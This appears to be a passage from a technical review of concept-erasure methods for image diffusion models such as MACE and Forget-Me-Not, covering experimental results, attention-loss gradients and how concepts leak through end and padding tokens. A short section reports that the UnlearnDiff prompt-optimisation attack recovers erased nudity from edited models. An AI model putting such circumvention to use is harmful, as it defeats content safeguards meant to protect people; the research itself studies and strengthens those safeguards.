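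The synonym scores depend partly on the words chosen. For "horse", the synonyms were "equine", "steed" and "mount", and CLIP detected a horse in only 45.74 per cent of the images the original model generated from them. Across all ten classes the figure was 83.64 per cent, so the synonyms usually did produce the object to be erased.

### Nudity and artistic styles

To erase explicit content, Lu and colleagues targeted the words "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". They generated images from the 4,703 prompts of the Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) dataset and ran NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, on the results. NudeNet detected 743 exposed parts in the original model's images, 424 after Forget-Me-Not and 111 after MACE. The next-lowest count was 123, after ESD. Images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which its developers trained on filtered data, still had 586.

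Unlike with the objects, Forget-Me-Not had a clear effect here, reducing detections of exposed female breasts from 266 to 155, though MACE reduced them to 16. The totals also include harmless body parts, and feet account for 39 of MACE's 111 detections and armpits for 17. MACE did not reduce detections of male genitalia, which NudeNet found seven times both before and after.

The same experiment measured the effect on ordinary images with two standard scores. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. MACE scored 13.42, slightly better than the original model's 14.04. The CLIP score fell from 31.34 to 29.41, the lowest of any method in the comparison. Lu and colleagues consider both scores within a reasonable range, but the drop in CLIP score suggests that the altered model follows ordinary prompts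 a little less closely.

The style test covered 200 artists, 100 to erase and 100 to keep, with 25 images for each. Lu and colleagues computed the CLIP score between each artist's prompts and the resulting images. A successful erasure lowers the score for the erased artists without changing the score for the retained ones. Forget-Me-Not scored 29.63 on the erased artists and 28.90 on the retained ones, the same as the unedited model. MACE scored 22.59 and 28.58. ESD erased more strongly, with 19.66, but its score on the retained artists fell to 19.55.

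A match to the second decimal suggests that Forget-Me-Not's training had almost no effect on these prompts. One likely reason is the number of targets. Forget-Me-Not has no procedure for erasing a hundred concepts, so Lu and colleagues trained it on all of them in parallel. In preliminary runs, training on one concept after another had given similarly mediocre results.

The set of artists is another source of uncertainty. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) left styles out of their later study, *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*. They found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 imitates a few famous painters reliably, but that for most others the result depends heavily on the random starting noise. The model may therefore have imitated some of the hundred "erased" styles unreliably even before erasure.

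### An independent rerun

All the results so far come from the team that built MACE. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested MACE and Forget-Me-Not with their own prompts and classifiers. Their erasure score is the percentage of images in which a classifier fails to find the target. With prompts that named one of 79 everyday objects, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 5.7 and MACE scored 98.6. Forget-Me-Not, which they ran on Stable Diffusion 2.1, scored 5.8, slightly below the unedited model's 7.3.

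The rerun confirms the wide gap on objects. It also shows that Forget-Me-Not is not merely too gentle, since it failed to remove the target objects yet lowered the model's success in drawing other, randomly chosen objects from 92.9 to 75.0 per cent. Wei and colleagues also tested art styles, though they did not erase a hundred at a time. Forget-Me-Not raised the erasure score there from 47.5 to 76.2, but the model's success with other styles fell from 53.0 to 17.2 per cent. Its lack of effect in the hundred-artist test therefore looks like a product of that setting, and its low specificity here is consistent with a loss that has no term to protect other prompts.

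MACE also made the model worse at drawing objects similar to the target. Its success rate on them fell from 94.5 to 79.4 per cent, compared with a drop from 94.4 to 91.6 for randomly chosen objects. Its erasure score fell from 98.6 to 70.5 when long descriptions replaced the object's name.

Wei and colleagues credit MACE's high score on named objects to its replacement concept, which is specific and unrelated to the target. If they are right, some of MACE's success comes from the refinement rather than from suppressing attention.

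### One hundred celebrities, component by component

The experiment that comes closest to separating the two erases a hundred celebrities at once. Lu and colleagues chose 200 people whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws well, put half on the erasure list and kept the other half to measure specificity. They generated 25 images of each person and checked them with the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, a face-recognition program. Some first names appear on both lists. For example, Bill Clinton and John Wayne were to be erased, while Bill Murray and John Lennon were to be preserved.

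They then built MACE up step by step. The percentages below are the shares of images in which the detector recognised the right person.

| Components | Erased celebrities | Retained celebrities | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 96.48 | 93.88 | 6.79 |
| Refinement only | 67.79 | 85.05 | 46.72 |
| Refinement, attention loss, weighted sum | 0.08 | 32.16 | 48.66 |
| Refinement, attention loss, closed-form fusion | 18.70 | 61.78 | 70.21 |
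| The same, with concentrated timesteps (full MACE) | 4.31 | 84.56 | 89.78 |

Refinement alone leaves 67.79 per cent of the erased celebrities recognisable, while the full method leaves 4.31 per cent. The refinement figure can change with λ₁ and the weight on preserved names, which trade erasure against preservation. Lu and colleagues note that refinement alone erases less when they prioritise preservation more.

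With the attention loss and a plain weighted sum, almost no erased celebrity is recognisable, but two-thirds of the images of retained celebrities also fail. Closed-form fusion recovers about half of the lost accuracy. Concentrating the timesteps then improves both results, raising accuracy on retained celebrities from 61.78 to 84.56 per cent and lowering it on erased ones from 18.70 to 4.31 per cent. Concentrating the timesteps should help most in this setting because the lists of celebrities are long and share many first names.

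The ablation never tests the attention loss alone, because every row includes the refinement. The step from 67.79 to 4.31 also adds the fusion and the timestep sampling, and it starts from a model that already processes the surrounding words differently. The table shows that training on attention adds a great deal to refinement, but not how much the masked loss would erase from an unmodified model or whether suppressing only the masked region works better than suppressing the whole map.

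The specificity figures for celebrities also need qualifying, because the preserved vectors pⱼ include the names in the retention group, the same hundred people on whom Lu and colleagues measure preservation. The 84.56 per cent success rate therefore applies to people whom the calculation explicitly protected, and it might be lower for celebrities in neither the erasure nor the retention group. Protecting a list of names is reasonable when the user knows what MACE must preserve, but Forget-Me-Not has no comparable list.

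In the same tests of erasing one, five, ten and then a hundred celebrities, Forget-Me-Not left most of its targets recognisable, and so preserved the other celebrities well. ESD erased its targets but often produced images without a face. MACE's harmonic mean fell when the number of erased celebrities rose from ten to a hundred, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge could be an obstacle to erasing thousands.

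*UnHype* (2026) uses the same protocol, with a hundred celebrities to erase and a hundred to keep. Later judgements of MACE are less favourable on specificity. In experiments on celebrities such as Bruce Lee and Marilyn Monroe, *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) reports that MACE can suppress the target strongly but can also distort the retained faces substantially.

### Erasing concepts in groups

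Tu and colleagues attribute some of this damage to treating each target separately. Celebrities have distinctive faces but are all people, so each erasure may also remove a little of what the model uses to draw any person. With enough names, the generic "person" deteriorates. The number of low-rank additions to train and store also grows with each name.

Their method organises the targets into a hierarchy. It uses CLIP to group similar concepts and a language model to name the category each group shares, so "jay", "macaw" and "bald eagle" go under "bird". Each group shares one low-rank addition. The 64 targets in the main experiment form 16 groups, which reduces the trained parameters from 28.5 to 7.11 megabytes. Most of the saving comes from two large groups, 30 celebrities under "person" and nine species under "bird", since eight of the 14 object groups have only one member.

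Within a group, training uses MACE's masked attention loss for each target in turn. Tu and colleagues worry that suppressing attention also harms the model's ability to remove noise, so they add the ordinary denoising loss outside the mask:

L = L_attn + 0.1 ‖(1 − M) ⊙ (ε − ε̂)‖²

Here ⊙ is position-by-position multiplication, ε is the true noise, and ε̂ is the model's prediction. If the picture shows a macaw on a branch, the first term suppresses attention to "macaw" where the bird is, and the second keeps the prediction accurate for the branch and the background. This restores the denoising loss, but only outside the target, where it cannot train the model to draw the target. The restored loss directly penalizes damage to the rest of the image, which neither Forget-Me-Not nor MACE does during training.

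A further constraint protects the shared category, "bird". The low-rank addition is a product RP, where P reduces a token's vector to five numbers and R turns these into a change in the key or value. Tu and colleagues choose P to be orthogonal to the main directions of the vectors that describe "bird", then freeze it and train only R. For any vector s in those directions, Ps is zero, so RPs is zero whatever values R takes. The addition can therefore change how the model treats "macaw" only through features that "macaw" does not share with "bird".

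In the main experiment, Tu and colleagues erased 30 celebrities, 30 objects and the four words for nudity from one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured how well the model preserved 100 other celebrities and 100 other objects.

| Measure | Forget-Me-Not | MACE | Concept hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased celebrities recognised (%) | 0.00 | 6.25 | 7.50 |
| Erased objects recognised (%) | 0.00 | 9.17 | 4.17 |
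| Exposed body parts detected | 0 | 158 | 121 |
| Retained celebrities recognised (%) | 0.00 | 78.50 | 83.38 |
| Retained objects recognised (%) | 0.00 | 50.63 | 65.00 |
| FID on everyday prompts | 407.6 | 18.36 | 17.92 |

Forget-Me-Not's row of zeros came from a model that also failed on the retained concepts. With an FID of 407.6, it was producing little but noise. In Lu and colleagues' test on a hundred artists, parallel training with the same method changed almost nothing. These opposite failures can both happen when the main safeguard is stopping training at the right moment.

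Tu and colleagues' hierarchical method erased celebrities slightly less well than MACE but did better on every other measure in the table. Its advantage grew as more concepts were erased. After erasing ten objects, MACE drew 92.87 per cent of the retained objects recognisably and the hierarchical method 93.38 per cent. With 20 objects and 20 celebrities erased, the figures were 59.12 and 73.88 per cent. Erasing people evidently makes a model worse at drawing objects too. Tu and colleagues add that their method may be less effective when the targets share no category.

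Tu and colleagues' ablation also helps with the question that MACE's ablation left open. Their method, as they describe it, has no closed-form refinement of surrounding words, and its additions start from the original matrices. Without the hierarchy and the protected category, the model still recognisably drew 5.40 per cent of the erased concepts and 67.81 per cent of the retained ones. When they also removed the denoising loss, these figures fell to 4.36 and 60.50, and the FID rose from 18.18 to 18.97. This left essentially the masked attention loss followed by fusion, which erased the named concepts slightly better than the complete method but did more harm to the rest of the model's output.

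The masked loss therefore seems able to suppress a concept without the refinement when the prompt names it directly. But Tu and colleagues tested the erased celebrities and objects only with prompts of the form "a photo of the macaw". No word follows the name in these prompts, so the test could not show whether later words would still bring the concept back.

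## What minimising an attention map changes in the network

Forget-Me-Not and MACE both train a denoiser to give the target tokens less attention weight. Neither loss specifies where that weight should go instead, or what should happen to the values the target tokens contribute. Some of this can be derived from the gradient of the loss, and MACE's experiments with keys and values help explain the rest.

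### The gradient at one image position

Take a single image position in one cross-attention layer. Let sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d be the score of token j before the softmax, and aⱼ its attention weight afterwards. If token n is the only target token, this position adds aₙ² to the loss. The softmax formula gives the effect of each score on aₙ:

∂aₙ/∂sₙ = aₙ(1 − aₙ)

∂aₙ/∂sⱼ = −aₙaⱼ for every other token j

By the chain rule, the gradients of the loss are

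∂(aₙ²)/∂sₙ = 2aₙ²(1 − aₙ)

∂(aₙ²)/∂sⱼ = −2aₙ²aⱼ

Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so the target token's score falls and all the others rise. Each rise is proportional to the token's current weight, so the score of a token with a weight of 0.60 rises twelve times as much as that of a token with a weight of 0.05.

Because of the factor aₙ², the gradient shrinks as the target's attention weight falls. When the weight is 0.15, the gradient on the target's score is 0.038. At 0.015 it is 0.00044, about 86 times smaller. If the scores could move freely under plain gradient descent, each further tenfold reduction in the weight would take about a hundred times as many steps as the one before. Optimisers such as Adam partly offset this by dividing each step by the recent size of the gradient. The square root in Forget-Me-Not's released code also helps, because for a single position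 it replaces 2aₙ² with aₙ. Even so, training is more likely to leave the target with a small weight than with none.

The same factor makes the push strongest at the positions that attend to the target most. Suppose "dog" has a weight of 0.15 at the 64 positions that show the dog and 0.03 at the other 192 positions of a 16 by 16 grid. The 64 positions then supply about 88 per cent of the total push on the word's scores, even without a mask. MACE's mask would remove the other 12 per cent. Squaring the weights therefore concentrates the push much as a mask would when an object has a compact map, but it would do so much less for an artist's name, whose map is probably diffuse.

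### Where the freed weight goes

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the prompt is "photo dog", the value of "dog" carries one unit of dog content, and the end and padding tokens carry 0.6 units. The start token and "photo" carry none because they come before "dog". The dog signal that reaches the image position is the sum of each token's weight times its dog content.

| Token | Weight before | Weight with "dog" at zero | Dog content | Signal before | Signal after |
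|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.706 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "photo" | 0.05 | 0.059 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "dog" | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| End and padding | 0.20 | 0.235 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.000 | – | 0.27 | 0.14 |

The attention loss for "dog" is now zero at this position, yet about half of the dog signal survives. The end and padding tokens contribute slightly more than before because they take over some of the freed weight. The result depends on the assumed 0.6 units, and if these tokens carried only 0.2, about a quarter of the signal would survive. The image need not change in proportion to the signal, since the denoiser might still draw the whole dog or leave it out altogether.

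The example lowers the score of "dog" and leaves the other scores unchanged. The actual gradient also raises the other scores, especially that of the start token. If the scores moved freely, the first small step would take weight from "dog", and a little from "photo" and the padding, and give it all to the start token. This would weaken the dog, but also everything else in the prompt. After enough steps, all the weight would be on the start token.

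A different design lets the developer choose where the attention weight goes. In *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* (2026), Schechter, Gal and colleagues add an artificial token, the eraser, to the attention layers of FLUX. They freeze the model and train only the eraser's key and a scaling factor. One loss term lowers the average attention on the target tokens, another preserves the other words' attention maps, and a third preserves the model's ability to reconstruct the training images.

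During training, the eraser's value is a copy of the target's value, so the picture can stay the same while attention moves from "Spiderman" to the eraser. When the model generates images after training, the value of a neutral word such as "person" replaces the copy, and the redirected attention adds a person to the picture. The original key and value of "Spiderman" remain in the model, so anyone who can remove the eraser can restore the original behaviour.

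### From scores to a shared key matrix

In Forget-Me-Not and MACE, the scores cannot change independently, because the layer computes every key with the same matrix. The target token's key is W_K uₙ, where uₙ is the token's vector from the text encoder. The gradient on this key is a weighted sum of the queries, with the largest weights at positions that attend strongly to the target, so training moves the key away from the image features that used to match it.

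Minimising the attention map changes W_K, which also moves the keys of other tokens. The shift is largest for tokens whose vectors resemble uₙ. For example, a rank-1 LoRA addition, the kind MACE trains for each concept, moves every token's key along the same line, by an amount that depends on one number computed from the token's vector. If "puppy" and "dog" give similar numbers, suppressing one also suppresses the other. That helps with synonyms but makes it harder to spare related concepts. This may be one reason why Wei and colleagues found that MACE damages objects similar to the target more than randomly chosen ones.

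### Why the value matrix learns only indirectly

A layer's attention weights do not depend on its values, so the loss on that layer's map gives its value matrix no gradient. The value matrix receives gradient only from the losses on later layers' maps. Its values change the image features that later layers use to compute their queries, and those queries change the maps.

The last cross-attention layer's value matrix gets no gradient from the attention loss, because no later attention map depends on it. In MACE, only the two closed-form stages can change that matrix.

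Goh, Cap and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, work through the same relationship for vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. Suppose an intervention changes the value of token j by dⱼ while the queries and keys stay fixed. The map is then unchanged, and the layer's output at one position moves by at most

Σⱼ aⱼ‖dⱼ‖

A change to a token's value affects a position only to the extent that the position attends to that token. Goh and colleagues also show that the effect can reach later layers through their inputs, though it does not necessarily grow.

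The attention loss therefore trains the value of "dog" to change the picture's features so that later layers attend less to "dog". It could do this by removing dog-like features, or by producing features that direct attention to the start token whatever the picture shows. The loss is equally low in both cases, but only the first erases the concept as intended.

### MACE with only keys or only values

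Lu and colleagues tested the two matrices separately while erasing a hundred celebrities. The runs appear to follow the full MACE procedure except for the choice of matrix and the number of training steps.

| Matrices trained | Steps | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Retained celebrities recognised (%) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 50 | 12.72 | 80.54 | 83.77 |
| Values only | 50 | 0.77 | 38.65 | 55.63 |
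| Values only | 25 | 3.28 | 62.74 | 76.11 |
| Values only | 10 | 10.47 | 77.81 | 83.26 |
| Values only | 5 | 12.72 | 80.45 | 83.73 |
| Values only | 3 | 14.46 | 81.70 | 83.58 |
| Values only | 1 | 15.39 | 82.37 | 83.48 |
| Keys and values | 50 | 4.31 | 84.56 | 89.78 |

Five steps on the values gave almost exactly the same result as 50 steps on the keys. Further training on the values erased more of the targets but badly damaged the images of other celebrities. After 50 steps, the detector recognised fewer than four in ten of the people MACE was supposed to preserve.

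The values respond quickly, even though the loss reaches them only indirectly, because they supply the content that enters the image. Even a small change to them can alter a face directly, whereas a change to a key only alters how much of that content each position receives.

The gradient also suggests why training both matrices does less harm than training the values alone. In a value-only run, the keys stay fixed, so the attention weights may stay fairly high, in which case the loss keeps changing the values. When the keys are trained too, the attention weights can fall, and the factor aₙ² then shrinks the gradient that reaches the values. This is only a hypothesis, because the ablation gives recognition rates but no attention weights.

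The one-step run is harder to interpret. Refinement alone left 67.79 per cent of the erased celebrities recognisable, compared with 15.39 per cent after a single update, but the next four updates together lowered the rate by less than three points. Extending that later trend back to zero steps gives roughly 16 per cent, far below the rate for refinement alone.

Some other difference between the runs probably accounts for most of the gap. The refinement-only model had no closed-form fusion, and it may also have balanced erasure and preservation differently. A run with fusion but no training steps would help separate these effects, but the ablation doesn't include one.

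The one-step result is therefore poor evidence that a tiny change to the values can erase a celebrity. It also makes the attention loss's share of MACE's overall effect less certain. Tu and colleagues' ablation supports the loss more directly, because the loss suppressed named concepts there without any refinement.

### Whether a low map is evidence of erasure

A low map after training may not show that the erasure worked, because attention to the target's name may not be what causes the target to appear. The dog example and Forget-Me-Not's fallback test both give reason for doubt. In the fallback test, the model still drew a middle-aged man when there was no attention on Elon Musk's name.

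A low attention map can also be a result of the object's absence rather than the cause. The attention weights depend on queries, which are computed from the image features. If the denoiser never starts to generate a dog, few positions will have queries that match the key for "dog", even if the key is unchanged.

The shape of a map is an equally unreliable guide. In an unedited model, an object's word usually has a compact map when the object appears and a diffuse one when it doesn't. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) found that more successful erasure went with more concentrated attention, the reverse of what this pattern would suggest. They tested six erasure methods, including MACE but not Forget-Me-Not, on prompts that named everyday objects. For each, they compared how often the target still appeared with how widely the attention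 to its name spread across the image.

Attention was more scattered when erasure failed than when it succeeded. In the sample maps for "horse" and "couch", attention spread into the background when the object still appeared in the image and stayed concentrated when the object was gone. Saha and colleagues call this counterintuitive. The six methods differ in many other ways, so the correlation is not enough to tell whether scattered attention causes erasure to fail.

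Spread also does not measure the size of the attention weights, which the erasure losses in Forget-Me-Not and MACE penalise. A word can have a compact map with very small weights or a diffuse one with large weights, so a successful training run could produce either shape.

Saha and colleagues also found that erasing an object can affect attention to the words that describe it. After "bench" was erased, attention to "wooden" moved from the bench to a bird in the same prompt, and the model drew a wooden bird. They measured this leakage with prompts that gave the target an attribute and named a second object. CLIP detected the attribute on the second object in 35.01 per cent of the unedited model's images and in 58.87 per cent of those from MACE. A likely cause is that "wooden" no longer had a bench to describe. The softmax alone does not explain the shift, because it only redistributes weight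 between tokens at the same position.

Attention weights are more informative when they stay high. In *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?* (2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues asked unaltered models to forget a concept and then draw it, using prompts such as "Please forget anything about Vincent van Gogh" followed by a request for his picture. The models still produced his portrait and his style.

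To see why, the researchers measured attention mass, which is the total weight on the concept's tokens, averaged over all image positions and then over the denoising steps. Compared with an ordinary prompt, the instruction lowered the concept's mass by an average of about 0.004. Even small absolute differences can matter because the start token often takes more than nine-tenths of the weight, but the researchers describe this drop as small relative to the concept's own mass too. The words of the instruction received attention but had little effect on the image.

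The text encoder showed a similar pattern. Across ten concepts, adding the instruction lowered the similarity between the prompt's embedding and the concept's by an average of 0.045. Removing the concept's words lowered it by 0.241. The generated images' similarity to the concept changed by an average of only about 0.0006.

This experiment shows that attention to a concept and the concept itself can persist together. The prompts barely lowered the attention and the researchers changed no weights, so the experiment does not show that the concept disappears when attention falls. UCE's results on objects showed that erasure does not require an attention loss.

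### Training the keys and values directly

If the aim is to change what a name contributes, a loss can act on its keys and values without going through the attention map. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, take this approach. The user chooses a generic anchor, such as "person" for Barack Obama. Let W₀ be an original key or value matrix, W the version in training, u the vector of a target token and g the vector of the anchor. The push loss is

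max(cos(Wu, W₀u) − m_push, 0)

It turns the target's key or value away from its original direction until their similarity falls to the margin m_push. At that point the loss is zero and the pushing stops. Without a second term, the new direction could be anything, so the pull loss keeps the target reasonably close to the anchor:

max(m_pull − cos(Wu, W₀g) / cos(W₀u, W₀g), 0)

The denominator is the similarity between target and anchor before training. In the main experiments m_pull is 0.40, so the target must keep at least 40 per cent of that similarity. Chatthee and colleagues use a ratio because the initial similarity varies between concepts. For 50 celebrities it averaged 0.482 and ranged from 0.126 to 0.881, so a fixed threshold would be too strict for some names and too lenient for others.

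Two more terms limit the damage. One keeps the anchor's keys and values pointing in their original directions, and the other keeps the denoiser's prediction unchanged when it receives pure noise and an empty prompt. Training takes 1,000 steps and changes only the key and value matrices.

Unlike attention suppression, this objective gives every value matrix its own gradient, including the one in the last layer, and its push and pull terms need no pictures of the target because they don't depend on the image queries. These terms apply to both the name and the end token, whereas Forget-Me-Not includes the end token only as an option. But the objective never measures attention, so a key that has turned away from its old direction could still match some queries well. The name would then keep its attention weight and contribute a different value.

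Chatthee and colleagues erased celebrities, artistic styles, and characters and products such as Mickey Mouse and the MacBook from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They report that in all three categories, no earlier method, including MACE, was better at both removing the target and preserving other images. Removing the preservation terms worsened the trade-off between the two, as did replacing the cosine similarities with squared distances, which MACE uses in its closed-form stages.

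To treat all methods alike, Chatthee and colleagues withheld the names of the people and styles on which they measured preservation. Methods that normally take a list of such names, as MACE did for its hundred celebrities, used the generic anchors instead. This is a fairer test of how well the methods preserve concepts nobody thought to list, but it doesn't show how they compare when a user can supply the names.

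The two methods also differ in how easily erased nudity returns. UnlearnDiff, an attack that optimises prompts to recover erased content, gave these results:

| Method | Success before the attack | Success after the attack | Average attack time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 55% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Push–pull anchoring | 8% | 83% | 11.5 minutes |

The large advantage on the original prompts mostly disappears once the attack can search for new ones. One likely reason is that the push loss constrains the matrices only at the vectors of the target name and its end token. Other vectors can still produce keys and values that lead the model to generate the content. Chatthee and colleagues did not train against such attacks and acknowledge that the model may remain vulnerable.

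They also tried the objective on FLUX with three targets. It left the targets recognisable in 1 per cent of images, compared with 33 per cent for UCE, and changed other images slightly less than UCE did. This preliminary test did not include MACE.

### Suppressing keys or values in a vision-language model

Goh and colleagues compare the two kinds of suppression more directly, though in models that answer questions rather than generate images. They tried to make LLaVA-1.5-7B forget some facts about a person, such as occupation or date of birth, and keep others, such as hobbies. The method, SIEVE, trains the values towards zero on examples the model should forget and keeps them close to the originals on examples it should retain. It also trains the model's answers directly, lowering the probability of forbidden answers and preserving that of permitted ones. For comparison, the researchers suppressed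 the keys instead.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions with a photograph. The altered questions ask about the forgotten facts using new wording and modified photographs.

| Questions | Original model | Keys suppressed | Values suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten facts, multiple choice | 69.67 | 21.13 | 20.06 |
| Forgotten facts, fill in the blank | 28.18 | 9.12 | 15.55 |
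| Altered questions, multiple choice | 50.16 | 49.28 | 44.43 |
| Altered questions, fill in the blank | 21.33 | 21.32 | 9.67 |
| Retained facts, multiple choice | 43.75 | 34.32 | 39.20 |
| Retained facts, fill in the blank | 29.59 | 5.51 | 27.95 |

Key suppression and value suppression both worked on the original questions, and key suppression was better at blocking the fill-in answers. But key suppression had almost no effect on the altered questions, and it destroyed most of the model's ability to fill in facts it was supposed to retain. Value suppression kept more of its effect on the altered questions, although the model still answered 44.43 per cent of the altered multiple-choice questions correctly.

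This appears to conflict with MACE's ablation, where training the values for 50 steps did far more collateral damage than training the keys for 50 steps. That damage may come from MACE's loss and not from changing the values as such. MACE trains the values only through the attention maps of later layers, and nothing in that stage preserves them for other concepts. SIEVE trains the values towards a stated target and has a separate term that preserves them on retained examples.

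Goh and colleagues argue that suppressing keys changes only the routing, so anyone who can restore the attention weights can still access the content. They illustrate this by supplying a hand-drawn attention map, but caution that their toy example does not establish robustness against such attacks. SIEVE also suppresses values across whole examples, not just at the tokens of a name, so its results may not carry over to image generators.

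## Leakage through surrounding words, end tokens and padding

An attention loss acts on the target tokens, but the denoiser receives all 77 positions of the encoded prompt. Forget-Me-Not's fallback test suggested that the other positions matter. Later experiments found that the residual information at those positions is sometimes enough by itself to produce the whole target.

### How the text encoder copies a concept

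Self-attention in the text encoder adds a weighted mixture of information from other tokens to each token's vector, and CLIP's causal mask limits that mixture to earlier positions. In "the dog sleeps", information about the dog can therefore appear in "dog" itself, "sleeps", the end token and the 72 padding positions. An attention loss on "dog" suppresses attention to only one of these 75 positions.

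CLIP's training helps explain why the end token would hold information about the concept. *Magnet* (Zhuang, Hu and Gao, 2024) points out that this training compares pictures only with the end token's vector and puts no direct requirement on the vectors of single words.

Some newer generators use Google's T5 text encoder, either alone or with CLIP. T5's encoder has no causal mask, so each token can draw on the words both before and after it. "The" can then carry information about the dog too. MACE's refinement of surrounding words can skip everything before the target with CLIP, but it would have to correct the whole prompt with T5.

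MACE does not change the text encoder, so these copies stay in the vectors after the erasure. They lose their effect only if the altered key and value matrices also map them differently, and the attention losses have no term that requires this.

### Drawing the target without its name

Lu and colleagues tested the copies directly by replacing the embedding of "puppy" in a prompt with that of the final end token. The model still drew a puppy. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, the final end token is presumably the last padding position, so even the end of the sequence held enough information for the model to draw a puppy.

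The other positions seem to have kept their usual vectors, so the model may have used many copies at once. The result also comes from sample images, with no success rate. But it shows that the model can draw a puppy without the word's own vector, and a loss on the target tokens suppresses attention only to that vector.

In *STEDiff*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test with the prompt "a man riding a bicycle". A single end token was enough to produce an image similar to the one from the full prompt. *Padding Tone* measured the same effect by keeping the end token and replacing all other positions with vectors from a padding-only prompt. The average CLIP score fell from 0.33 with the full prompt to 0.31 with the end token alone in Stable Diffusion 2, and from 0.34 to 0.30 in Stable Diffusion XL.

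All these tests used unedited models. They show what information is available outside the name, but an erased model might use it less.

### What the end tokens decide

Yi and colleagues compared the influence of the words and the end tokens by swapping the end tokens, including padding, between the prompts in 3,000 pairs. In 2,000 of the pairs, both prompts consisted of an adjective and a noun. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a brown bird when given the words of "a brown chair" and the end tokens of "a blue bird". The object generally came from the end tokens, while a colour or texture could come from the words.

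Another experiment swapped only the end tokens' keys or only their values. The scores below are the probabilities that a visual question-answering model answers yes to questions such as "a blue bird?".

| End-token vectors swapped | Match with the prompt that supplied the words | Match with the prompt that supplied the end tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 0.7127 | 0.2379 |
| Values only | 0.3724 | 0.3984 |
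| Keys and values | 0.3325 | 0.4441 |

Images from mixed prompts match the prompt that supplied the end tokens moderately better than the one that supplied the words, and two other measures of the match give the same result. Ordinary prompts from the same collection scored higher, at 0.8999, so the images from mixed prompts match neither prompt well.

Swapping the keys alone had little effect. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the start token, which takes most of the attention and leaves little for the end tokens' keys to redistribute. An erasure that only shifts where the end tokens receive attention would therefore leave most of their influence intact.

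Yi and colleagues also explain why the words can still control colour. The end tokens fix the object's shape early, and the words' attention maps then follow that shape. Once the outline is a bird, "brown" can still change the colour of the feathers, but "chair" can no longer produce a chair.

Magnet shows that this division has limits. Zhuang and colleagues encoded "black sheep" and "blue apple" and removed the colour from different parts of the encoded prompt. When they removed it only from the noun's vector, the colour still appeared in the image. When they removed it only from the end and padding tokens, the images looked more realistic but lost the requested colour, although the colour word apparently remained in place. The colour survived with "red chair", an ordinary combination. A word may therefore be able to supply an attribute by itself only when the attribute is common for the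 object, as brown is for birds but blue is not for apples.

This is the biggest problem for erasure when the target is an object, because the end tokens have the most control over which object appears. An artist's style behaves more like an attribute, so suppressing attention to the artist's name might remove more of it. But the attributes Yi and colleagues varied in their simple prompts were colours and textures, and a painter's style may behave differently.

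The words also matter. When Yi and colleagues replaced all the word vectors with zeros and kept the end tokens, the match with the prompt fell from 0.8999 to 0.7467. When they kept the words and replaced the end tokens with zeros, it fell to 0.5392. An erasure that dealt only with the end tokens would still let the words convey the concept, though more weakly.

Part of the end tokens' advantage comes from their number. A three-word prompt leaves 73 positions for the end token and padding. When Yi and colleagues repeated the words of a prompt to fill more positions, the images followed the words more closely. The end tokens nearest the words also had more effect than those further along.

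The end tokens affect the image mainly early in generation. Swapping them for just the first few of the 50 denoising steps changed the image almost as much as swapping them throughout. MACE trains mostly on later steps, so it rarely fits the altered matrices to the noisy images from those early steps.

### When padding carries content

These experiments changed the end token and the padding together, so they cannot show whether the padding matters separately. *Padding Tone* examines the padding alone in six models. The researchers encoded each prompt normally, then replaced the vectors for either the words or the padding with "clean pads", which come from a prompt made only of padding and contain nothing about the original prompt. For each model and condition, they generated ten images from each of 500 prompts.

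The table uses the kernel inception distance (KID) to compare these images with images generated from the full encoded prompt. KID compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike.

| Model | Text encoder | KID with clean padding | KID with clean words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
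| FLUX | Frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | Trained | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | Trained | 7.37 | 0.48 |

The first three models use pretrained text encoders that stay frozen while the denoiser trains. Replacing their encoded padding barely changed the images, and images generated from the padding alone were mostly unrelated to the prompt. Stable Diffusion XL, which also has frozen encoders, gave similar results.

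The text encoders of the other two models were trained to help generate images. LDM is an early latent diffusion model whose encoder was trained together with the denoiser, and LLaMA-UNet connects a language model to a U-Net. In LLaMA-UNet, the padding produced images closer to the originals than the words did, so an erasure that ignored the padding would miss the main way the prompt affects the image.

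Most of the content in the padding was near the prompt's words. Images generated from only the first fifth of LLaMA-UNet's padding had a CLIP score of 0.30, compared with 0.23 for the second fifth and 0.17 for the third. The language model had been fine-tuned with LoRA, and reducing the LoRA's strength reduced the number of padding positions that carried content. This supports the view that training put the content there.

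FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 are exceptions in another respect, because their padding can pick up content later, inside the denoiser's joint attention.

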